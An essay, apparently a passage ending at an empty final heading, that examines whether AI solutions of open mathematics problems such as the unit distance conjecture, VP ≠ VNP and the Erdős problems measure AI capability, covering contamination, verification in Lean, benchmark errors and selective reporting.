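# Solved open mathematics problems as a measure of AI capability

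## What an open problem is and what a capability metric has to do

Since the middle of 2025, AI systems have solved mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. AI companies, mathematicians and journalists tend to treat each solution as a sign of how capable the systems have become. But mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was. Some problems stayed open for a century, and others needed only one short idea. If nobody can say how hard a problem was, it is unclear what an AI's solution shows about the system's capability.

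Some people consider a solved open problem the best evidence of AI capability, because the system had no answer to copy. Others think it shows little, because nobody knew how much effort the problem needed. A third group trusts only the share of problems a system solves from a list fixed in advance. Judging between these views requires some basic vocabulary and an idea of what a capability metric is for.

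### Open problems, conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer in the literature. One example is whether there is a fast method for recovering two prime numbers from their product. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) A method is "fast" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits in the product. Nobody has found such a method for ordinary computers or proved that none exists. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that online banking relies on the assumption that none does.

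A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2.

A proof starts from accepted assumptions and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from earlier ones. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and the proof takes one line: $(2a+1)+(2b+1)=2(a+b+1)$.

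A counterexample is a single object that shows a general claim to be false. For example, consider the claim that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 upward. It holds for the first forty values, $n=0$ to $n=39$, but $n=40$ is a counterexample because it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

### Difficulty, notability, fame and length

People run these four together constantly, and much of the argument over AI and mathematics comes from doing so.

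Difficulty is the effort that a given solver, human or machine, needs to find a solution. It depends on what the solver already knows, so it can change while the problem stays the same. The mathematician Michel Talagrand offered a $2,000 reward for solving both a conjecture about convex shapes and a related question, and nobody claimed it for years. Then Antoine Song of the California Institute of Technology translated the conjecture into a statement about picking random points in space. Scientific American reported that after that, the conjecture suddenly looked tractable.

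Notability is how much mathematicians would care about a solution, regardless of how hard it was to find. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method from 1983 always settles on the right answer. Neither its inventor, Yurii Nesterov, nor anyone else had been able to prove this in 42 years. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ryu judged the problem's notability and difficulty separately. Ryu said it was not the most important problem, though ten people Ryu knew would appreciate a solution, and said of its difficulty that "certainly it wasn't that easy."

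A problem's fame is how many people have heard of it, and it is a poor guide to notability. *Homomorphism polynomials complete for VP* (Durand, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) called VP versus VNP probably the most important open question in algebraic complexity theory, but few people outside computer science would have recognized the name.

Length is the easiest of the four to measure and probably the most misleading. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any $n>2$) ran to 129 pages. The version that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in 2026 so that a computer could check the proof has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Proofs can also get shorter. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical disturbance in the pattern of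 the primes, do not exist. Within weeks mathematicians were posting simpler versions, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also quotes Andrew Granville, who with others had spent decades failing to find a proof, an effort that the three-page length does not reflect.

### How a solution gets checked

Traditionally, experts check a proof by reading it. This is slow (Wiles's took months) and sometimes fails. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure", roughly a consistent way to label their points with complex numbers. The six-dimensional sphere was the hard case, and an influential 1996 paper claimed that it has no such structure. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a complex structure on this sphere that Claude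 had helped to find, and that mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong. If they are right, specialists missed an error for thirty years in a paper they knew well. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the new paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check."

Lean removes most of the work of checking a proof. It is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a computer checks every step. People still have to "check the fine print", as Spencer puts it, by confirming that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

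In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) dismisses objections of this type in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, arguing that Lean certifies proofs well beyond what a journal would demand and that deniers of AI progress seize on slight mismatches between the code and the prose. He seems right on the question of truth, because a theorem that Lean accepts is proved. But anyone who wants to count solved problems still needs to know which theorem it was.

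Some problems need much less machinery than Lean. A verifier is a program that checks proposed solutions to one particular problem. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a 10 by 10 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The verifier looks at every triple of chosen points, at most 161,700 of them, which takes a laptop a moment. There are $2^{100}$ possible sets of points, about a 1 followed by thirty zeros. A good search skips nearly all of them, but it still has far more to do than the verifier. (The verifier can confirm only that a set obeys the rule. To show that no larger set exists, someone needs a proof.)

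The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard an answer is to find and how easy it is to check. In the standard example, a computer can multiply two enormous primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from their product would take far longer than a human lifetime with the best methods known. This gap makes open problems attractive as tests because nobody has to know the answer in advance, only to recognize it. It also means that checking an answer doesn't show how much effort it took to find.

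### What a capability metric needs

A capability metric is a quantity meant to track what AI systems can do. It has to measure the ability it names, so if that ability is finding new mathematics, retrieving an old proof should not count. Quanta Magazine notes that the extra power of earlier models seemed to come from resurfacing forgotten proofs in obscure references. Results can also be distorted by contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or search results. The organizers of First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, tried to avoid this by choosing ten research questions that were unlikely to have appeared in either. Human help also makes a result harder to attribute to the AI. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs with useful pieces in them, and Ryu picked out the correct pieces and fed them back, so the result reflects what the two could do together. They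 worked this way for about twelve hours over three days before even a simplified version was done.

A metric also has to allow comparison between systems and over time. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, does this well within any one year because every entrant gets the same six problems. Its weakness is that the problems are puzzles with known answers. Open problems avoid this weakness, but once someone publishes a solution to one, later systems may have been trained on it, so the problem is no longer the same test for them.

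The metric should also not depend on which results get published. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." Selective reporting hides the solve rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted under stated conditions. Tao and three colleagues reported every result when they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It beat the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8. The improvements were mostly small, so 23 out of 67 is not quite a solve rate, but readers can see how many problems were attempted.

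Laboratories sometimes disclose failures. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. But in the attempt, Claude raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Laboratories are less likely to announce failures that yield nothing.

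### From olympiad gold to November 2026

Google DeepMind has worked on mathematics with AI since 2018, but most of the results that people now argue about are much more recent.

- July 2025: models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by solving five of the six problems, which won Aaronson a 100-dollar bet.
- October 2025: Ryu and ChatGPT settled Nesterov's question.
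- February 2026: AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half of the First Proof questions within a week.
- May 2026: an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...".
- July 2026: OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, about networks, and Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, the subject of Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.
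- August 2026: Alpöge and Claude found the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere.
- September 2026: OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to find a "singularity", a breakdown, in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.
- October 2026: OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, together with the number of problems attempted, in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*; later that month came the two disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.
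- November 2026: Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and accompanied by millions of lines of Lean, which Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported on the 20th; three days later both laboratories published proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

### VP ≠ VNP

The VP ≠ VNP result gives a rare chance to compare two systems on one open problem. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Anthropic posted its proof first, and OpenAI followed about four hours later.

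The question concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For an $n \times n$ table, both add up products that take one entry from each row and each column:

$$\operatorname{perm}(M)=\sum_{\tau} m_{1,\tau(1)}\, m_{2,\tau(2)}\cdots m_{n,\tau(n)}$$

Here $m_{r,c}$ is the entry in row $r$ and column $c$, and $\tau$ runs over all the ways to match rows with columns. The determinant has the same terms, except that half of them have a minus sign. The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Gaussian elimination does it in a number of steps that grows like a power of $n$, while the best known method for the permanent takes about $2^n$ steps.

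In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent. Lance Fortnow explains the details in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and may reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials with moderate degree and a moderate number of variables that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent is "complete" for VNP over most number systems, including the real numbers, so if it had small circuits, everything in VNP would too. To prove VP ≠ VNP over those systems, it is therefore enough to show that the permanent has no small circuits.

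Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. A polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k\log n$ for every fixed $k$, so circuits of polynomial size are not enough. The bound outgrows polynomials slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is only $n^3$ for a table with 134 million rows. OpenAI's proof has the exponent $5/4$ in place of $4/3$, so its bound is slightly weaker. We can use these bounds to rank the two proofs, but to rank the systems we would also need to know what each laboratory spent.

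*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages, with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. Both laboratories' proofs end with diagonalization, the construction of something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls this "the oldest trick in the book" but stresses that a highly nontrivial compression step comes before it. Neither laboratory used the approach that specialists had prepared, a research program by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni that brings in algebraic geometry.

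### What was still open

The best-known list of open problems is the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems of 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. Yam News (November 2026), in a report on the status of the seven, listed these among the ones still open late that month:

- P versus NP: whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In other words, is the generator–verifier gap ever unavoidable?
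- The "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a proof that a theory of the strong nuclear force allows no particles of arbitrarily small positive mass, or of none.
- The Hodge conjecture, about which features of certain geometric shapes come from polynomial equations.
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about how many fractional solutions certain cubic equations have.

VP versus VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and researchers had long regarded it as a warm-up. Solving it may not bring P versus NP much closer because, as Computational Complexity points out, algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. A computer using random numbers can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. The corresponding question for ordinary logic circuits is as hard as anything in NP, even when the circuits are very shallow.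 Fortnow concludes that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine." Aaronson, writing the same day, thought that a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon, but would not guess whether "soon" meant the next day or the next year.

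## The view that a solved open problem is the strongest evidence available

When an examiner calls a question hard, that is one person's judgment, and the examiner already knows the answer. When a problem is open, the evidence that it is hard is that mathematicians have tried it and failed. Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, makes this argument in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*. Romik calls open status "a strong, honest signal" of difficulty, and thinks that any AI success on such problems would be "a credible demonstration of reasoning abilities" at or above a professional's level. (Epoch AI is a research group that tests AI models. Romik helped it choose problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved questions.)

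A test author can overestimate how hard a question is, but a record of decades of failed attempts by specialists is hard to fake. This argument applies only to problems that people have tried to solve, since a question published in 1975 and then forgotten is also open. For this reason, the FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* specifies that its problems must have "resisted serious attempts to solve them."

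The second argument is that finding one major theorem is enough to show that an AI system can find one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the best AI results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Similarly, one mile run in under four minutes was enough to show that a person could do it, and no number of slower runs counts against that.

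People who build tests out of open problems also argue that these tests measure the right thing. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that success on open problems "directly measures what we ultimately want to know", which is whether AI can push a research field forward. Success on problems with known answers is only indirect evidence of this. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, calls this the primary reason for using open problems and treats the absence of leaked answers as a secondary advantage. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, make a similar case for unsolved questions in general. They argue that exam questions tend to be hard but of little use to anyone, and that the questions people ask chatbots tend to be easy, while unsolved questions are often hard and have answers that people want.

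### Why known answers are a problem

A model that has seen a test's answers may repeat them from memory. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a set of olympiad-style problems, warned that later models would probably absorb those problems in training and could then score well by recalling them. One way to check for this effect is to change the numbers in a familiar problem. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) cites an experiment in which Srivastava and colleagues did this to MATH, a widely used test, and found a significant gap between models' scores on the original and altered versions.

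Contamination doesn't always have a visible effect on scores. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found online solutions to 88 university-level proof problems and none for another 126, and the models did about equally well on both groups. So contamination might explain a high score, but sometimes it doesn't, and readers usually can't tell from the score whether it does.

An open problem removes most of this doubt, but not all of it, because there is no complete solution to memorize. A problem listed as open may have been solved long ago. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate, posted what Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user found the answer in a 1977 paper by Erdős. A model may also have read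 partial results and informal discussions of a problem that really is open. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) acknowledges this and notes that human mathematicians work the same way. That seems right to me as a matter of definition, since very little human mathematics would count if using the literature disqualified a result.

### FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 was an attempt to build a known-answer test without these weaknesses. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), Epoch AI built it with over 70 mathematicians, who wrote new problems and kept them unpublished. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones several days.

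A computer grades each problem, so each needs a definite answer, often a whole number. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise, and it doesn't have to prove that the answer is right.

The FrontierMath problems were not completely secret. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about the arrangement.

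Then the answers turned out to be unreliable. In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12 that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Such errors can make a model look worse than it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered one public problem as worded, but the wording was wrong. The June corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

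By then the top score on the test was close to the maximum, so the test could measure little improvement in the next model. GPT-5 Pro had solved 13% of Tier 4 in late 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on the corrected version, which works out to 40 of its 41 private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.8%.

Open problems still left much room for improvement. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 unsolved Erdős problems Epoch AI gave it. Comparing this result with near-perfect marks on research-level questions with known answers is a little unfair, since this time the model had to write its proofs in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. Even so, those marks clearly didn't mean that the model could solve most of the questions researchers were stuck on.

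### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance conjecture is the best example for this view. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With neighboring points one unit apart, a row gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős found that a grid does better if the "unit" is a longer distance within it. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. Counting both orders and all the signs, a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{65}$. For $\sqrt{1105}$ the number is 32. Shrinking the whole grid turns the chosen distance into 1. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, this gives about

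$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $c>0$. Since $\log\log n$ keeps growing, very slowly, the exponent sinks back towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. Nobody could prove this, and the best upper bound is a constant times $n^{4/3}$, which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984.

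On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The exponent therefore does not tend to 1 as $n$ grows. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics.

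### The number theory behind it

A point in the plane can stand for a complex number, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers. To get more unit distances, Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that goes roughly as follows.

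1. Take a sequence of number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions. Each has degree $2f$, a measure of its size, and $f$ grows without limit. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich supplies such a sequence in which another quantity, the discriminant, grows no faster than exponentially in $f$.
2. Choose the sequence so that one fixed prime, 101 in the paper's example, breaks into as many factors as possible in every field. Combining these factors in different ways produces a huge supply of numbers with absolute value 1. The supply grows exponentially in $f$, and the denominators stay bounded.
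3. The whole numbers of each field, divided by a fixed denominator, form a regular lattice in $2f$ dimensions. Take the lattice points in a bounded region and project them onto the plane. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 to a point moves its projection by exactly one unit.

For some constants $A>1$ and $B>1$, the resulting set has $n\le A^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12(AB)^f$ unit distances. Since $A^f\ge n$,

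$$\tfrac12(AB)^f=\tfrac12\left(A^f\right)^{1+\log B/\log A}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,n^{1+\log B/\log A}.$$

The extra term $\log B/\log A$ doesn't depend on $f$, so it stays put as $n$ grows, and that is enough to refute the conjecture. (The factor of ½ makes no difference in the long run.)

Much of this was already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar way of combining prime factors, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers of fields in which infinitely many primes split. Alon and colleagues describe letting the degree grow as a new ingredient. So the model had probably read about most of the ideas it used, but no paper contained the answer.

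### The check, and what people added

Nine mathematicians wrote this companion paper to the model's proof, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman. OpenAI had asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he was soon convinced. If a human had written a paper with this result, Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation."

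Computer checks of the proof followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems. A version that derived the missing background from first principles took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, compared with 18 pages for the model's prose proof.

The model's proof gave no value for $\delta$. The companion paper's simplified argument gives about $6\times10^{-38}$. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached 0.014. OpenAI was already able to mention this result on the day of its announcement. Even with Sawin's exponent, $n^{\delta}$ doesn't reach 10 until $n$ is about $10^{71}$ points. But the conjecture was about long-run growth, so any fixed positive $\delta$ refutes it.

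Others quickly followed up on the result. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online thread about the best exponent that opened on May 21 and an optimized certificate from June 6. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that a set of real numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers is still open. This work is some evidence that the model had found a method with further uses, though it was people who extended it.

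### The record of failed attempts

Mathematicians clearly cared about this problem before it was solved. Alon, who often heard Erdős mention it in lectures, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Bloom also vouched for the problem's importance before anyone knew that a model would solve it. On April 16, 2026, about a month before the announcement, he put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who thought that all Erdős problems were trivial.

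Some of the failed attempts are documented in detail. Tsimerman looked for a counterexample in number fields, which was the right place, but used fields of bounded degree. Tsimerman also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. In the companion paper, Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. This testimony is probably the most useful in the case, because it comes from a first-rate number theorist who started on the same approach and gave it up.

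Steven Senger's attempt is weaker evidence because it aimed to lower the $n^{4/3}$ upper bound, which the model did not improve. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) contains notes from work done mostly between 2015 and 2021, with the admission "I got stuck." Bloom suspects that most of the human effort went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős believed it and decades without a better construction seemed to support him. The record therefore shows that many capable people failed to settle the question, but it contains far fewer serious searches for a counterexample.

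### One success gives no scale

As an existence proof, a solved problem shows that a system reached some level at least once. It doesn't show how often the system would do so again or how far it is ahead of other systems. If one model solves a famous problem in May and another solves a different one in August, those results alone don't show whether the second model is better.

Supporters of this view largely accept the point. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* said that its collection of open problems would give no score for comparing models. It replies that mathematicians can rate each problem's importance in advance, from "moderately interesting" up to "breakthrough". People can then say, for example, that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but none rated higher, and they can't change the ratings afterwards to make a success look bigger or smaller. The first problem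 solved was rated moderately interesting, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the solution merited that rating.

Solved open problems show the best result AI has achieved so far, which is useful for following the field as a whole over several years. They don't measure any particular model's capability. Two models with the same best result could differ enormously in how often they reach it, and a model's best result can never go down.

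Another option is to have models attempt the same problem many times. After verifying the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, which gives a more graded measure than a single success. But this only works for models trained before the solution came out.

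## The view that a solved problem shows little because its difficulty was never known

Romik's "honest signal" depends on mathematicians having tried a problem and failed. For many open problems there is little sign that anyone tried. Sceptics think this undermines most of what people conclude from AI solutions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A solution is evidence of ability only as far as we know how hard the problem was.
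2. Before anyone solves a problem, nobody knows how hard it is.
3. Once someone has solved it, people judge how hard it was by looking at the solution.
4. So a count of solved problems has no fixed unit. One solution may stand for an afternoon's work and the next for decades of it.

Few critics defend all four statements. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* relies on the first to criticize the unit distance result. The essay argues that OpenAI would have to show that earlier models could not have found the counterexample. Otherwise, the company may have tried many open problems until one was solved, or written better prompts, or there may have been "something uniquely easy about this problem." The essay adds that a mathematician reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was publicly available.

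Thomas Bloom defends the second premise in his commentary for Epoch AI's collection of open problems. He points out that mathematicians have misjudged difficulty "many times", often learning of their mistake when someone found a surprisingly simple proof. He helped choose problems that were probably out of reach of current techniques, but says there is no guarantee that they were.

Bloom also lends support to the third, since he expects that the difficulty of some of these problems may have to be "adjusted with hindsight." Daniel Litt, writing alongside him, thinks that many of the problems "can only really be evaluated in retrospect." But Litt only partly supports the sceptics, because he thinks we learn the most in retrospect. Experts can often tell from reading a solution whether the model did something new or only scaled up old ideas or computing power, though reading it won't establish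 how much effort it took.

On the fourth, Bloom writes that no number or set of numbers will capture how well AI has done on the collection. He recommends reading the solutions and the experts' comments on them. The best place to test all this is a much larger list that Bloom runs himself.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) spread his problems across more than 1,000 papers and many letters. Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so in early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it online. According to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones.

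Each problem on the site has a status, most often "open". Some open problems carry a more specific label, such as "falsifiable" for a problem that a finite counterexample could settle. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, asked which of these labels should count as open, because the site's color coding and underlying data file don't make that obvious.

A disclaimer on the site explains that "open" reflects the current belief of its owner, Bloom. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blunter description, which is roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A problem can therefore be listed as open even if there is no record of anyone trying to prove anything about it.

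Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the database held 1,221 problems on October 17, 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved. Since Willems's first snapshot, the number of resolved problems had grown by 224, and their share of the list had risen from 35.5% to 47.2%. The number of unresolved problems had hardly changed, because Bloom kept adding new ones.

The database doesn't show how many of the 224 problems AI helped to settle, and Willems warns against guessing from the release dates of models. In February 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* put the number at about 100 since the previous October, based on a web page started by Terence Tao. The total must be higher now. The database also seems to be out of date, since it gained only 11 resolved problems between the start of September and October 17, even though in October OpenAI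 released more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the Erdős problems that Bloom considers especially hard.

### One experiment on 700 problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng and colleagues reported the outcome for every answer.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
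| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New answers to a problem or part of one, as far as the team could tell | 5 |

The team's experts judged that none of the five new answers deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The answer to problem 1051 did lead to a paper after people and AI systems generalized it. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty."

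That conclusion covers only the problems that Aletheia managed to answer. Many of the other several hundred may be extremely hard, and a system that solves only the easiest problems on a list will make the whole list look easy. Still, when AI was reported to have solved an open Erdős problem in late 2025, experts had usually not spent decades struggling with it.

### Problems that nobody had worked on

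In November 2025 Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem had been open for almost 30 years, but in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously thought about it in that time. He himself had just typed it into the site and moved on. The version that Aristotle solved comes from two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997, and the solution is short. Bloom judged the problem to be about as hard as a competition problem.

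The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was a little more generous in the same thread. He thought solving an Erdős problem that few people had considered was a bigger deal than solving a random question from an obscure paper, provided the statement was right and the result was new. That is reasonable, but it concerns how much people care about the problem and doesn't show how difficult it was.

Sometimes there is independent evidence that a problem was easy. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one. Then somebody noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so at least one examiner had judged a very similar problem suitable for school students. This matters for the third premise because the examiner made that judgment long before the AI solution.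 Bloom, by contrast, called problem 124 easy after seeing a short proof.

### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, then a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 on Bloom's site looked too straightforward to be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which found a paper with the answer. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The ten full solutions were old proofs by human mathematicians, but some people thought they were new when OpenAI announced them. According to Scientific American, most of the roughly 100 AI-assisted changes to problems' status by February 2026 also came from literature searches like these.

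Such answers can be very hard to find. A 1981 paper settles problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

Finding a forgotten proof is useful and takes some skill, but it isn't the skill people have in mind when they hear that an AI has solved an open problem. It can also be hard to tell whether a system found an existing proof or devised its own. For three of Aletheia's 13 good answers, including the one to problem 397, the system produced an argument and people later found a published solution. Feng and colleagues found no sign of copying in its reasoning logs, but they admit that it might have absorbed the solution during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism."

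The longest and most laborious part of the project was checking for older solutions and checking that each answer addressed the intended problem. This work reduced the number of solutions counted as new from nine to five. Feng and colleagues think even these five may well have occurred years ago to someone who didn't consider them worth publishing.

### Questions that Erdős did not mean to ask

Of Aletheia's 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem other than the intended one. Some statements on the site, or in Erdős's own papers, had an omission or a small error that made them too easy. More often the wording was ambiguous, and Aletheia, which had not been given the site's conventions, answered a valid but unintended reading.

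A problem can be misstated even when it is copied accurately from its source. Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75, but outside experts then explained that the question as written was not the intended one. Erdős had made the mistake in a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site had copied the question faithfully.

Problem 124 may have a similar history. Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to address it. Bloom speculates that Erdős also meant to ask the harder version in 1997 but miswrote it.

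Lean does not help here, since it checks a proof of whatever statement it is given. In Problem 741, the answer to one part depends on how the density of a set is defined. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to the set. For irregular sets, this share may not approach a fixed value as more numbers are counted, so mathematicians use several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that a Google DeepMind agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and that the question is still open under a third.

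### Problems that really were hard

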